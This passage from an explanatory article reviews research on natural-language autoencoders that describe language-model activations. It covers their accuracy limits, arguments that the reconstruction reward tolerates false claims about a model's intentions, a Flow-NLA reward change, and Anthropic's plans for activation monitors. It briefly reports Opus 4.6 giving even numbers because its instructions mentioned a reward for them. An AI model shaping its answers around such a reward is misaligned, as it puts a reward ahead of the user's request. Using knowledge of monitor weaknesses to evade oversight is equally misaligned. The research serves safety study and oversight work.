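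As a remedy, Dingeto proposes changing the target model. During further training, linear heads at one layer predicted chosen words from the input, which forced the model to keep those words readable at that layer. A new NLA then produced the correct words 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the control, and the target's language-modelling loss rose by only about 0.01. The method can't be used to read an existing model without changing it.

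Extra capacity didn't make the descriptions reliable, even though the words were easy to read from the activation. Dingeto tried injecting the activation as several tokens, adding an MLP, and training a head to detect the words inside the describing model. Just before the model began to write, the head detected the words with 79 to 81 percent precision, but only 56 to 63 percent of the words the model then wrote were correct. A model with 3 billion parameters did no better than one with 0.5 billion. The information had reached the describing model, so a larger adapter would not have solved the problem.

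### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that errors of this kind follow from the reconstruction test, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. They imagine an NLA writing that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to reconstruct the vector, the second could be deleted, or replaced with a false account of the model's purpose, without lowering the reward.

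Šekrst and Geld's paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, but it offers a different reading of Anthropic's deletion test. In that test, removing false claims close to the text's subject hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated false ones. The two authors would expect this result if claims closer to the subject help the reconstructor more, with true claims usually the closest. All the deleted claims concerned the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that the model is planning or deceiving.

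Interventions can test such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, Opus 4.6 tended to give an even number when asked for an odd one, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common. Both results show that the edited part of the description corresponded to something that influences the model's output, but not that the rest of the description was true.

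A decoder can therefore depend heavily on an activation and still describe it wrongly, so dependence and accuracy need separate tests. Researchers can test dependence by giving the decoder a different activation and checking whether the description changes, or by measuring how well the activation can be rebuilt from the description. They can test accuracy by comparing the description's individual claims with the input text, an independent probe or the effect of an intervention.

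### Changing the reconstruction reward

Lek and colleagues kept the reconstruction approach but changed how it scores descriptions. The usual reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. If μ(z) is that average, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The lowest expected error is therefore 2 with or without the description, so training doesn't reward the description for including this useful information.

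Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards the decoder when the description helps remove the noise. The description "horizontal" now helps, because it means that a noisy vector between right and up must have started as right. The table compares this reward with the usual one and with the released NLAs. Classification measures how often the judge could identify properties of the source text from the description.

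| Target model | Training | Classification | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released NLA | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Usual reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
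| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Usual reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 8 to 17 points compared with the usual reward, though most claims still lacked support in the text. Classification stayed about as accurate. Predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became slightly worse on Qwen and Apertus and better on Gemma. The change in reward seems to matter, though Lek and colleagues note that the runs also differed in other ways, which limits this conclusion. They explain mathematically why some true information earns no reward under the usual method, but not why training adds false claims.

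### Monitoring activations directly

Anthropic has nevertheless made tools of this general kind part of its safety work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the company's interpretability team now prioritizes research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Using NLAs as continuous monitors would take a lot of compute, because they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run them on every token during a production model's reinforcement learning.
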